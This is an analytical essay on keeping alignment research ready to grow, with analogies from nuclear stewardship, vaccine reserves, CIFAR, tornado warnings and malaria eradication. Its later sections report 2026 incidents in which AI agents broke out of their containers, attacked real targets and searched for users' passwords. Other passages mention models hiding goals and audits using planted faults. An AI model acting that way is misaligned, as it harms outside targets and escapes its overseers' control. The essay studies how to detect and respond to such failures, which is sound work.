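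### Nuclear weapons without nuclear tests

The United States carried out its last nuclear test in September 1992. In the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*, the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who began fieldwork among weapons designers at Livermore in 1987, describes a meeting the energy secretary called in May 1993. The directors of the weapons laboratories, who wanted more tests, argued their case against three physicists who favored a ban. The meeting went badly for the directors, and on the second afternoon one of them offered to keep the weapons reliable without testing if the laboratories kept the same resources. The stockpile stewardship program grew out of that offer. Its budget started at about $4.5 billion a year and later passed $8 billion.

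The laboratories inspect stored weapons, replace aging parts, simulate explosions, and check the simulations with experiments. Some of these experiments, called "subcritical," compress plutonium with explosives without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025) counts 34 of them between 1992 and May 2024. The laboratory directors report on the weapons' condition every year.

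The program is much larger than a small core. According to GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026), the contractor workforce is about 59,000 people at eight sites, though many of them make or maintain weapons rather than do research. The NNSA, which runs the weapons complex, requested $4.2 billion for research, technology and engineering alone in fiscal 2026. The program is good evidence of what generous funding can preserve, but it doesn't show what a cheap scheme could do.

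Los Alamos lost staff early on despite generous funding. Between 1993 and 1996 it hired about 115 scientists and engineers while more than 400 left, according to *TRUTH is Generated HERE* (McNamara, 2006), which draws on six years of fieldwork there. In the late 1990s a group of its weapons designers set up TITANS, a two-year classified course for newcomers who had never seen a nuclear test. Students write a thesis and defend it before senior designers. At Sandia, the engineering laboratory, about a dozen junior engineers spend a year learning how the weapons program works.

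McNamara doubts that archives alone preserve much, because a document from an old test means little to someone who doesn't know what its writers were trying to do. One retiree spent his afternoons annotating data from a 1980s test because newcomers would not know what could have distorted it. Veterans' stories in the TITANS lectures, including those about embarrassing failures, may have taught the students as much about judgment as the physics did.

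### Gusterson's doubts

Gusterson thinks that nuclear tests determined designers' standing as well as whether their weapons worked, and that newcomers trained by working on the tests. *A Pedagogy of Diminishing Returns* (Gusterson, 2005) compares three generations of weapons scientists and describes a field in "involution", where training becomes longer and more formal while advances become smaller.

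He credits Livermore with finding new forms of apprenticeship, but in his Institute for Advanced Study essay he keeps returning to a senior designer's remark from 1995 that an inexperienced designer with a computer code is like a drunk driver who is wrongly sure of his own judgment. Sherry Turkle, who studies how people use technology, heard the same comparison from senior scientists, as she reports in *Virtual Nuclear Weapons Design and the Blur of Reality* in The MIT Press Reader. One of them said that older designers had all written a code from scratch, whereas younger ones modify other people's without understanding every piece. Another said that he could check whether a program solved its equations correctly, but that it was much harder to tell whether the equations were the right ones.

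Most of these complaints come from older experts whose standing depended on testing. McNamara noticed that worry about lost knowledge was strongest among the specialists stewardship had pushed aside. But some of the younger designers Turkle met also sharply criticized the new simulation tools, so age alone does not explain the division.

Stewardship experiments can also prove the program's own experts wrong, which is the best answer to Gusterson. In 2012 the Department of Energy complained that shots from Livermore's giant laser were producing less energy than the codes predicted. The laboratory had expected that by the end of that year it would get more energy out of a target than the laser put in, but it didn't do so until December 2022. Its physicists must have learned from ten years of missed predictions something about when to distrust a code. Alignment researchers could find their own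 mistakes in a similar way, by testing their audits on models with planted faults.

### How quickly testing could resume

The official readiness time for a nuclear test is 24 to 36 months from a presidential decision. That delay isn't necessarily a sign of lost skill, because McNamara reports that preparing a test could take several years even during the Cold War. A 2012 National Academies study, cited by the Congressional Research Service, found that complying with safety and environmental rules would take more of the time than technical work.

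Other estimates differ, partly because they refer to different tests. A Pentagon official quoted in Defense Daily's *DoE Could be Ready to Go With Minimal Nuke Test in Nevada* thought a test with minimal instruments would take only months to prepare. Scheber (2025) wants the government to "restore" the ability to run a fully instrumented test within two years, which implies that the government no longer has that ability. Nobody can check these figures without ordering a test.

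The NNSA has had no separate budget for test readiness since fiscal 2010. It relies on subcritical experiments and other laboratory work to keep the necessary people in practice. This is economical, since the work is useful whether or not testing resumes, but it keeps some specialists in practice better than others. The physicists who designed instruments for underground tests had less to do after 1992. Recruitment fell sharply, and by 2000 the average age of technical staff in their division at Los Alamos was 49.

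The arrangement may soon face a real trial. President Trump announced in October 2025 that the United States would resume nuclear testing. In a February 2026 memo, quoted in the Arms Control Association's *NNSA Charts Buildup as Delays Mount*, the NNSA told staff to carry out his directive. But the fiscal 2027 budget request had no line for nuclear testing, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026).

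The NNSA is also trying to expand weapons production, which is a better test of growth because there are already results. Williams (2026), who heads the agency, told Congress that it would focus on production and no longer solely on stewardship. The agency finished the first B61-13 bomb, a variant of the B61-12 that the plants were already making, in May 2025, almost a year early. A new uranium building, by contrast, is about six years late, and its cost has risen from $4.73 billion to $7.45 billion. Growth was quick where work had never stopped, which fits the case of Fogbank, the warhead material that the weapons plants had to relearn how to make, although new construction often runs late for other reasons.

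GAO also found that the NNSA had ranked 46 research facility investments for the next 20 years without fully assessing the staff they would need. Officials had focused on the buildings to meet a deadline. An alignment funder could easily do the same by planning for computing power and neglecting staff, because computing power is easier to count than researchers' judgment.

### Vaccine plants kept on standby

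Governments can also pay a company to keep production capacity available. In 2012 the US health department gave contracts worth about $400 million to three centers that would develop products against biological threats and make vaccines in an emergency. The centers were Emergent BioSolutions in Baltimore, a group led by Texas A&M University, and a Novartis plant in North Carolina. Federal auditors reviewed the program two years later and said it was too soon to judge its effect.

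COVID-19 tested this arrangement. In June 2020 the government ordered $628 million of work from Emergent, mostly to reserve space in its factories. The same month, an official sent to inspect the Baltimore plant warned that it did not have enough trained staff. Emergent began making ingredients for the Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca vaccines in the same building, and in early 2021 material from the AstraZeneca vaccine contaminated the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, ruining up to 15 million doses. Regulators halted production for more than three months. Congressional investigators reported in 2022 that nearly 400 million doses' worth of vaccine had been destroyed because of the plant's problems, which they attributed partly to inexperienced staff and high turnover.

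The contracts had preserved the building but not a workforce used to making vaccines at that scale. The plant would have needed hundreds of new people anyway, and making two new vaccines at once was a risk that more practice might not have removed. The failure still matches what RAND expected of shipyards that hire too many new designers at once.

The program also invested in the wrong technology. The first Covid-19 vaccines Americans received were messenger RNA vaccines that Pfizer and Moderna made in other factories. The Texas center worked on Novavax's vaccine, which US regulators did not authorize until July 2022. The North Carolina plant, which had a new owner by then, made seasonal flu vaccine every year. That kept its staff in practice, but for a different kind of product.

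The European Union tried to avoid both problems with a scheme it agreed in 2023. It pays manufacturers up to €160 million a year to reserve capacity for 325 million doses, or about 50 cents a dose. The contracts are spread over several vaccine technologies, and manufacturers have to keep their lines up to date. No pandemic has tested the scheme yet.

Computing power is the part of alignment research most like a factory, and a funder could similarly pay to keep some in reserve. This would speed growth only if trained people were ready to use it, and it would not preserve researchers' skills or help anyone notice that alignment was proving hard after all.

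### A small group with a long grant

In the early 2000s most machine-learning researchers had lost interest in neural networks, the technology behind today's AI models. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) started a program for researchers who were still interested in them. Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto led it, and Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio were among its members. The program reportedly cost less than $400,000 a year. Universities already paid the members' salaries, so CIFAR could spend its money mainly on regular workshops and on summer schools where students learned methods that few departments taught.

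The program preserved skill because its members kept building neural networks and sharing what they learned about making them work. They were also among the first to see the evidence shift in favor of networks. Around 2010, networks began to beat established methods of speech recognition. In 2012, Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered an image-recognition contest and got 15.3% of the images wrong, against 26.2% for the runner-up.

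Companies then hired the members and their students, who trained others inside Google, Microsoft and Facebook. The field changed direction within a few years. CIFAR therefore did well on all three tests for less than the $1 million a year assumed earlier for one alignment researcher.

People remember this program because it succeeded, and there is no list of long-term grants to unpopular subjects that stayed unpopular. Other groups, including one in Switzerland, kept working on neural networks without CIFAR's help. The breakthrough also needed fast graphics chips, made for video games, and a huge collection of labeled photographs assembled by researchers in the United States. Once neural networks won contests, it was easy to see that they worked, but a core group of alignment researchers might have to persuade people with much less obvious evidence.

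### Designs for alignment

These cases best support the design that keeps some researchers working on live problems with the newest models, including how the models behave on long tasks and whether audits of them can be trusted. Researchers already do this work at the AI companies, at non-profits such as Redwood Research, and at the UK's AI Security Institute, which has a budget of about £66 million a year for this and other work. At $1 million each, 60 researchers would cost $60 million a year. A core group like this passes the first two tests. How fast it can grow depends on how many of its members can mentor, so a funder should count mentors separately and pay each of them to supervise at least one newcomer, even in quiet years.

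A reserve of former alignment researchers would be cheaper, though none seems to exist. Members would have other jobs, perhaps training models at AI companies, and spend 20 days a year on exercises. Paying 100 members $2,000 a day would cost $4 million a year, plus perhaps $1 million for organizers and computing.

Under the earlier guesses, 100 researchers who had left for three years without any practice would be worth 25 current ones. If a contract raised the share who returned from half to 80%, and exercises kept 80% of their skill current, they would be worth 64. The extra 39 would cost about $130,000 each. Both 80% figures are hopeful guesses. Employers might refuse to release people in an emergency, when AI companies would want the same staff, and the reserve would have to rely on its contracts, without the laws that protect military reservists' jobs.

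An exercise could use a model with a planted fault. In 2025, Anthropic ran one in which four teams tried to discover a hidden objective its researchers had trained into a model. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, failed. Such exercises would also let organizers track reservists' skill from year to year. The exercises would have to use recent models, or reservists would only become good at auditing old ones.

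Posts in universities and government institutes protect researchers from a company's change of plans. A tenured professor can work on an unpopular subject for decades and train students in it. Supporting 20 academic posts with a few students each might cost $10 million a year. Canada founded an AI safety institute in 2024 with C$50 million over five years, and CIFAR runs part of its research program. In 2025 the UK's institute and several partners launched the Alignment Project with £15 million in grants, mostly for outside researchers. But ministers can redirect government institutes. In 2025 the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Professors also learn little about new models without access to them, so academic posts need some agreement with the companies.

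A funder could set money aside and release it when an agreed event occurs. Scheber proposes a similar arrangement for nuclear testing, in which an escrow account would pay for the first preparations once they were needed. Grants like this would shorten the delay between a warning and a funded plan, which lasted five years in New York's tuberculosis epidemic. No funder appears to offer such grants for alignment research.

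Funding that depends on a trigger can arrive late or not at all if the trigger is badly chosen. In 2017 the World Bank sold $320 million of pandemic bonds, whose buyers would lose money if a serious outbreak met certain conditions. An Ebola epidemic that began in 2018 killed more than 2,200 people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, but the bonds released no money because the terms also required at least 20 deaths in a second country. The bonds paid about $196 million during COVID-19, but not until April 2020.

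An alignment fund that waited for a public disaster would repeat this mistake, since models too capable for people to check may cause no visible incident. It might be better to release the money when most auditing teams fail a test to find a fault planted in the newest model. The fund could also make a smaller payment earlier, on weaker evidence, so that it would not depend on one threshold. Funders would have to approve the recipients in advance, and somebody would have to keep running the tests.

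Reserved computing power and model access would matter most in the months after alignment proved harder than expected. At an assumed $2 an hour per chip, running 1,000 advanced chips all year costs about $17.5 million. An option to rent them at short notice should cost less, but it might be worth little unless companies were competing for chips then. Model access is harder to buy, because AI companies control the terms of their agreements with METR and other outside evaluators. A contract that required access for a fixed number of years, whatever the audits found, would be more reliable. The US National Science Foundation has given $9 million to a service at Northeastern University that lets researchers remotely study the internals of large, publicly available models.

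Records of failed work are probably the cheapest item. Having each of the 60 core researchers spend a week a year writing up failures would cost $1.2 million a year. Google DeepMind's interpretability team published such a record in 2025, showing that a popular tool for finding concepts inside a network did worse than a simple method at detecting harmful requests, and said it would put less effort into the tool. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, so a later team might be able to repeat a failed experiment on the original model. Given McNamara's doubts about archives, newcomers should use these records in training, for instance by predicting why a method failed before reading the answer.

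The table rates each design on the three tests. The ratings are judgments, and the costs use the assumptions above.

| Design | Preserves tacit skill | Notices a reversal | Grows fast | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 researchers on live problems | Yes | Yes | If enough can mentor | $60 million |
| Reserve of 100 former researchers | Partly | Seldom | Yes, if employers release them | $5 million |
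| 20 university posts | Yes | If they have model access | Slowly | $10 million |
| Trigger grants | No | No | Yes, if trained people are available | Interest or other uses forgone |
| 1,000 reserved chips | No | No | Helps a little | Up to $17.5 million |
| Records of failures | Partly | No | Helps newcomers | $1.2 million |

Without the trigger grants, the designs cost about $94 million a year, a little over a quarter of what Coefficient Giving committed to technical AI safety, security and training in 2025. A funder with a tenth of that money should probably drop the chips first and keep a few researchers on current problems, because the trigger grants and the reserve both depend on people who still follow the newest models.

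### When a core has too little to do

The obvious objection to a standing core is that the best researchers want hard problems and will leave if alignment looks easy, while those who remain will have to invent work to justify their salaries. Some evidence on recruitment supports this. After Germany decided to phase out nuclear power, the number of nuclear science students fell sharply, although regulators needed experts until the last plant closed. *Tacit Knowledge Involvement in the Production of Nuclear Weapons* (Buffett, 2013) compares this with weapons work.

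Evidence from nuclear stockpile stewardship is mixed on whether researchers find such work interesting. Some scientists at Livermore told Gusterson that it was boring, but McNamara found almost no boredom among the designers at Los Alamos. One newcomer from an Ivy League doctoral program compared working on a nuclear explosion to reading data from a star. He had an interesting problem to solve even though nobody would ever detonate the result. CIFAR's members were excellent even while their subject was out of fashion, perhaps because only people who cared about it would have stayed.

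The charge of invented work is harder to dismiss. Mello, Lichterman and Weida (1999) argued in *The Stockpile Stewardship Charade* that the weapons laboratories had created artificial challenges and that keeping the laboratories lively had become an aim in itself. These critics opposed much of what the laboratories did, but another critic, Ray Kidder, was a veteran Livermore designer. He proposed replacing old weapons with exact copies of tested designs. The laboratories instead let the designs change a little with each refurbishment, which requires someone to judge whether the changes matter. There are good reasons for this method, since Fogbank showed how hard an exact copy can be, but it also requires more designers.

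In the 1980s, the nuclear weapons laboratories insisted that they could not vouch for their weapons without testing. Within a decade, once their funding was secure, they were vouching for them without tests. They may have learned something in between, but a funder should be wary of experts whose conclusions follow their budget. A core group of alignment researchers would have the opposite temptation, to keep finding signs that alignment is harder than it looks.

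Alignment researchers get new systems to study more often than weapons designers do. The United States has not fielded a completely new warhead design since it stopped testing, whereas AI companies release new models every few months, and each one gives a core something new to investigate. The objection is therefore strongest if AI progress slows and audits stay good for years, but a core would then also be less urgent. If progress continued, a shortage of real problems would more likely mean that the core had chosen its projects badly.

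Part-time work could also help. Members of the core group who spent half their time on other machine-learning research would be less bored and have less need to exaggerate the danger, because the group would not be their only employer. They would lose some skill at alignment research, as submarine designers lost design skill when they spent too long supporting existing boats. Two days a week on alignment might be enough to prevent this, but nobody has measured it.

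A funder can also make exaggeration harder. Before each experiment, the researchers could state which result would lower their estimate of the danger, and an outside group could repeat some of the experiments. CIFAR reviews its programs about every five years, which gives slow work time to produce results but still lets CIFAR end unproductive programs. Reviewers from outside alignment might struggle to tell useful projects from busywork, and reviewers from inside would mostly be friends of the people under review. But anyone can count how many planted faults a team found. If a core kept missing them, it would not be worth its cost, even if its reports were alarming.

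## The credibility cost of reviving concern

A core of researchers who found that alignment was harder than it had looked would still have to persuade managers, funders and legislators, who might reply that the same field had recently told them not to worry. The core could fail at this point even if all five premises of the argument for having one were true.

Weather researchers sort forecasts by whether forecasters issued a warning and whether the event then happened. The same grid works for alignment.

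| | Alignment proves hard | Alignment stays easy |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers warned | Correct warning | False alarm |
| Researchers reassured | False all-clear | Correct reassurance |

After a false alarm, people have prepared for something that didn't happen and may ignore the next warning because they think the researchers exaggerate. If researchers instead give a false all-clear, people relax and cut budgets, and the researchers have to admit that their earlier advice was wrong when they issue the next warning. People may then doubt that the researchers understand the problem at all.

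### Tornado warnings

The best evidence on false alarms comes from American tornadoes, because about three-quarters of the National Weather Service's tornado warnings are false. The share of warnings that are false, called the false-alarm ratio, varies from place to place. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) used this variation to study tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. It estimated how many people each tornado would kill or injure given its strength, the length of the warning and other factors, and then checked whether the local false-alarm ratio affected the number of casualties.

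In the study, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher where the false-alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher. The effect appeared across all the areas and periods used to calculate the ratio. The study counted casualties but did not observe whether anyone ignored a siren.

In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) surveyed people within a month of each storm about what they had done. Where the county's false alarm ratio (the share of warnings that were false) was ten percentage points higher, the odds that someone had taken any protective action were about 18% lower. But people had little idea what the ratio was. Nearly two-thirds rated how common false alarms were in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although in most areas more than half of the warnings were false. It is therefore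 unclear how false alarms could have made them stop heeding warnings, and Trainor and colleagues urged significant caution about their result.

A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), found no such effect. Among more than 4,000 people surveyed in the southeastern United States, the actual false alarm ratio did not predict whether they took protective action. On average, they guessed that 39% of warnings were false, when the true figure was about 87%. After a false alarm they mostly felt relieved, and 58% said they would be more likely to listen to the next warning, though people don't always do what they say they will. About 30% of respondents lived in counties where every warning in five years had been false, so there may have been too little variation to reveal an effect.

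An experiment also showed little sign of the effect. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), people decided night after night whether to salt a town's roads, with advice that was sometimes wrong. Lim and colleagues report that lowering the false alarm rate did not significantly change how often people followed the advice.

Missed tornadoes damage trust too. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, found that people who thought the warning system made errors trusted the Weather Service less, and people who trusted it less were less likely to say they would act on a future warning. Forecasters therefore can't protect their reputation just by warning less often. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, forecasters have in recent years required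 stronger evidence before issuing a warning, so they raise fewer false alarms but miss more tornadoes and give people less notice.

### How often a good warning would be wrong

An alignment core would face the same choice. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that alignment is about to prove hard, and the core runs one test a year. The test gives a bad result 80% of the time if alignment is about to prove hard and 10% of the time if it isn't. In a given year, the chance of a correct warning is 0.05 × 0.8 = 4%, and the chance of a false alarm is 0.95 × 0.1 = 9.5%. About 70% of the core's warnings would be false, nearly the same as for tornadoes, even though the test is good.

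The core could demand stronger evidence before issuing a warning. If that cut the test's false alarm rate from 10% to 2% but raised the share of reversals it missed from 20% to 50%, only 43% of warnings would be false. Because so much is at stake, the first test is probably better, provided funders know in advance that most of its warnings will be false.

Tornado research may exaggerate the damage from repeated false alarms, since this core would raise one only about once a decade, while the counties in the southeastern surveys had about 13 warnings each in five years. But sheltering from a tornado takes a family half an hour, whereas responding to an alignment warning might mean delaying a company's product for months. People are likely to be less forgiving of a false alarm that caused them more disruption.

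Alignment warnings, unlike tornado warnings, can also look false in hindsight because researchers then fixed the problem. Jan Leike's worried memo of early 2025 later looked wrong, partly because a colleague had trained out much of the bad behavior. Anyone tallying the field's past warnings should count such cases separately.

### Malaria after the eradication campaign

The World Health Organization's campaign against malaria shows what can follow a false all-clear. *Analysing malaria events from 1840 to 2020* reports that in 1955 the organization's governing assembly called for eradicating malaria everywhere except Africa within five years. The campaign relied mainly on DDT, an insecticide that kept killing mosquitoes for months after workers sprayed it on house walls.

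Nájera, González-Silva and Alonso (2011) describe the programme's confidence in *Some Lessons for the Future from the Global Malaria Eradication Programme (1955–1969)*. A UNICEF official told the agency's board that a campaign would take four or five years, followed by three years of consolidation. The planners assumed that they already knew everything they needed and that more research was unnecessary. They even thought experienced malaria specialists might get in the way, because they kept adapting the plan to local conditions. WHO instead trained new, preferably young staff to follow the central plan. The field had therefore begun to lose its most experienced people while the campaign still seemed to be succeeding.

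The campaign shrank the area where people caught malaria. But the United States, which had supplied more than 85% of WHO's special malaria fund, stopped contributing in 1963. Mosquitoes and parasites were becoming resistant to the chemicals, and the disease was returning to places that had been free of it. In Sri Lanka, a model country for training specialists, the surveillance system did not respond to four years of worsening figures before a major epidemic in 1968. In 1969 the assembly conceded that some countries could not eradicate malaria soon and should try to control it instead.

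UNICEF and other large supporters then moved their money to general health programs. *The Global Health System* (Keusch, Kilama and colleagues, 2010) reports that foreign aid for malaria control stayed below $20 million a year from 1975 to 1994. The supply of specialists had already suffered. The malaria researcher Ian McGregor recalled that the apparent end of the disease had removed any reason to train scientists in it, and that "it took 10 years and a war to halt this tragic trend." The war was in Vietnam, where drug-resistant malaria led the US Army to pay for research. In the 1970s the national programs also lost professional staff who might have designed a new plan. They kept the workers who sprayed houses under the old plan, who had formed unions and were hard to lay off.

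Renewed support took decades.

| Step | Year | Years after 1969 |
|---|---|---|
| WHO and partners start a research program on tropical diseases | 1975 | 6 |
| Health ministers agree on a broad malaria plan in Amsterdam | 1992 | 23 |
| WHO launches the Roll Back Malaria partnership | 1998 | 29 |
| Donors create the Global Fund for AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria | 2002 | 33 |
| Interest in worldwide eradication returns | Late 2000s | Almost 40 |

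*Some lessons for malaria from the Global Polio Eradication Initiative* gives the last date. Between 2002 and 2007 the Global Fund raised $1.6 billion for malaria, more than four times the foreign aid for malaria in the 20 years to 1994. Much of the new money and research went through organizations outside WHO. Keusch and colleagues write that important funders' confidence in WHO's leadership was at an all-time low in the 1990s, although they do not blame this on malaria alone.

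Lost credibility explains only part of the delay. The economic crisis of the 1970s cut budgets, oil shortages made insecticides expensive, and AIDS later drew attention away. Malaria also mostly killed people in poor countries, who had little influence over donors. *Malaria resurgence*, a review of 75 resurgences, found that 68 had been blamed on weakened control programs, and that the most common reason given for the weakening was a lack of money. But only 45 of the 273 explanations it collected were based on detailed analysis.

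The case still resembles the situation described in the argument for a core. WHO's planners believed that an existing method was enough and that research could stop, and a funder might believe the same about default training. When the method failed, donors did not resume funding research into better ones, and many concluded that the goal itself had been a mistake.

### The reception of the 2026 incidents

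Concern about AI revived much faster. The summer's break-ins by AI agents prompted an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in which more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta asked the US government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary. Nolan reports that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and that both companies endorsed the letter within hours. Some people in the industry credited the letter for the training pauses that followed.

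Members of Congress opened their own inquiry in August, when Representative Greg Casar led a request to Anthropic for records of its incidents. On September 2, Casar called the company's reply insufficient because Anthropic had not said how often its models had left their containers in the past year, or whether anyone at the company had noticed odd network traffic earlier. He was also unimpressed by the assurance that the safeguards on released models would have prevented the incidents, since nobody outside Anthropic could test this without the logs.

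The White House response was friendlier to the companies. On September 29 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press reported that Trump promised around the same time never to "stifle" AI. Within about ten weeks, the incidents had led to much public concern and several temporary pauses, but no binding federal limits.

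The events of 2026 followed a year of encouraging audits, which makes them a small example of a false all-clear. They seem to have damaged mostly the companies' credibility. Few people concluded that alignment researchers had discredited themselves, and both OpenAI and Anthropic asked METR to investigate.

Anthropic also had to withdraw its reassuring first account, published on July 30, which accepted that the models had attacked real targets because they thought the internet was simulated. After more experiments, Anthropic wrote that it "should have avoided making such strong claims" about Claude's beliefs when its evidence was what Claude had said. It blamed the error partly on wanting to disclose the incidents quickly.

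Wanting to publish quickly was reasonable. If Anthropic had waited for its experiments, outsiders would have learned of the break-ins weeks later and might have suspected a cover-up. But it could have published just as quickly and said that the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation, while noting that this interpretation relied on their written reasoning, which can mislead. The later findings would then have answered an open question instead of contradicting a conclusion. Anthropic has since released the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident so that others can check its interpretation.

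### If nothing had broken

Roon, a pseudonymous commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, welcomed the pauses but hoped that next time companies would slow down before anything went wrong, though recent history gives little reason to expect that they will.

Before the incidents became public, Anthropic had reported the same faults in the price-fixing simulation and in a model that searched a computer's running processes for users' passwords. No comparable letter or training pause followed those reports. The weaker response was partly justified, because the earlier behavior was milder and harmed nobody outside the company. But anyone willing to act on technical evidence alone could have done so after the earlier reports.

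Visible harm doesn't always revive concern. Malaria's return was visible in hospitals across South Asia in the 1970s, but donors still stayed away. Research picked up when the disease affected American soldiers. The AI incidents of 2026 were public, but it may have mattered as much that they harmed companies in the AI industry and in countries where AI is regulated and financed.

Suppose the evidence is purely technical, and no customer has complained. In 2031, after five years of clean audits, a small team trains models on long simulated projects and finds that many of the models hide their goals. Critics could say that the experiment was artificial, that the released models pass every test, and that the researchers need a crisis to keep their funding. Each objection would be reasonable, and answering them would take more experiments, whose results people would also have to believe.

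In the Mythos 5 case, Anthropic needed weeks of experiments to reject the innocent explanation, even though it knew that outside computers had installed a malicious package. Without the package, the same evidence might never have received more than a paragraph in a technical report.

Technical warnings can still persuade people who are already paying attention to the risk. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of internal tests, without releasing it to the public. But it made that decision two months after the attack on Hugging Face, when its managers had good reason to take a bad test result seriously. After five years without an incident, the same result might have led only to a request for more testing.

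### Making it cheaper to change one's mind

Researchers can attach conditions to good news. "Current models behave well on work that people can check" stays true if later models misbehave on work that people can't check, but researchers would have to withdraw the claim that "alignment is easy." Leike's essay of January 2026 made this distinction when it described researchers as still working on easy mode. Someone who had written that could warn of problems six months later without contradicting themselves.

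Warnings can also be qualified with probabilities. *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* compared five ways of showing the chance of a tornado with the Weather Service's usual warning, which outlines the area at risk without giving probabilities. In two experiments, people who saw probabilities understood the danger better and trusted the warning more, although color-coded versions caused some misunderstandings. But forecasters can check their percentages against thousands of storms. A core group of alignment researchers would have no such record behind an estimate of, say, a 5% chance that alignment will prove hard after all, and they should admit that the number is a guess.

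Advice tends to lose its conditions as it is passed on. When managers of the malaria campaigns complained that WHO's expert committee was too vague, the committee gave them figures for when to stop general spraying, such as fewer than one infection a year for every 2,000 people. The committee insisted that local experience should guide the decision, but Nájera and colleagues report that the managers soon treated the figures as thresholds for moving to the next phase. An AI company could likewise treat an audit score as a threshold, even if its researchers had hedged it carefully.

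Researchers could also protect their credibility by writing down, while they are still confident, which results would change their minds. A researcher might state in 2027 that they would withdraw their reassurance if auditing teams missed more than a third of planted faults. If that happened in 2031, funders would already have seen the rule behind the new warning, so it would look less like a sudden change of heart. Without such a rule, people can take years to respond. In the malaria campaign, scientists confirmed resistance to the drug chloroquine in 1960, but the assembly did not ask for a review of the strategy until 1967.

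A list, written in advance, of results that would change researchers' minds will miss some failures. A rule about planted faults would not have caught Mythos 5, because its auditors had never imagined the situation it was in. Researchers should therefore treat the listed results as sufficient reasons to change their minds, but not the only ones. Anthropic has promised clear criteria for what it will publish about its models' behavior and when. That would make its disclosures more predictable, but it is a different commitment from stating what evidence would change its view of alignment.

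Finally, companies can keep the people who reassure the public separate from the people who test the models. In July, Anthropic was both investigating its own models and explaining them to the public, and it had a commercial interest in the answer. METR's investigation separates the two jobs, under an initial eight-week agreement that can be extended. If a company's executives declare a model safe and an outside group publishes only what it measured, a later reversal damages the executives' reputation more than the testers', and people may still listen to the testers.

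This works only if testers have access to the models and someone uses their results. After the malaria campaign, researchers and control programs worked together less, and an Indian evaluation described "a curious rivalry between the malaria programme and outside research bodies." Much of the research had little bearing on what the programs did.

Outside testers also have an incentive to find problems, since problems bring them work and attention. They can counter the suspicion this creates by publishing good results as prominently as bad ones. METR agreed in March 2026 that the catastrophic risk from one of Anthropic's models was very low, which should make it harder to dismiss as a group that always sees danger. *False alarms and near misses* (UCL Warning Research Centre, 2023) advises agencies that transparency can reduce skepticism and build trust in both the message and its source. For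 an alignment core, that would mean publishing its full record of warnings, including the ones that came to nothing and the ones that led to a fix.
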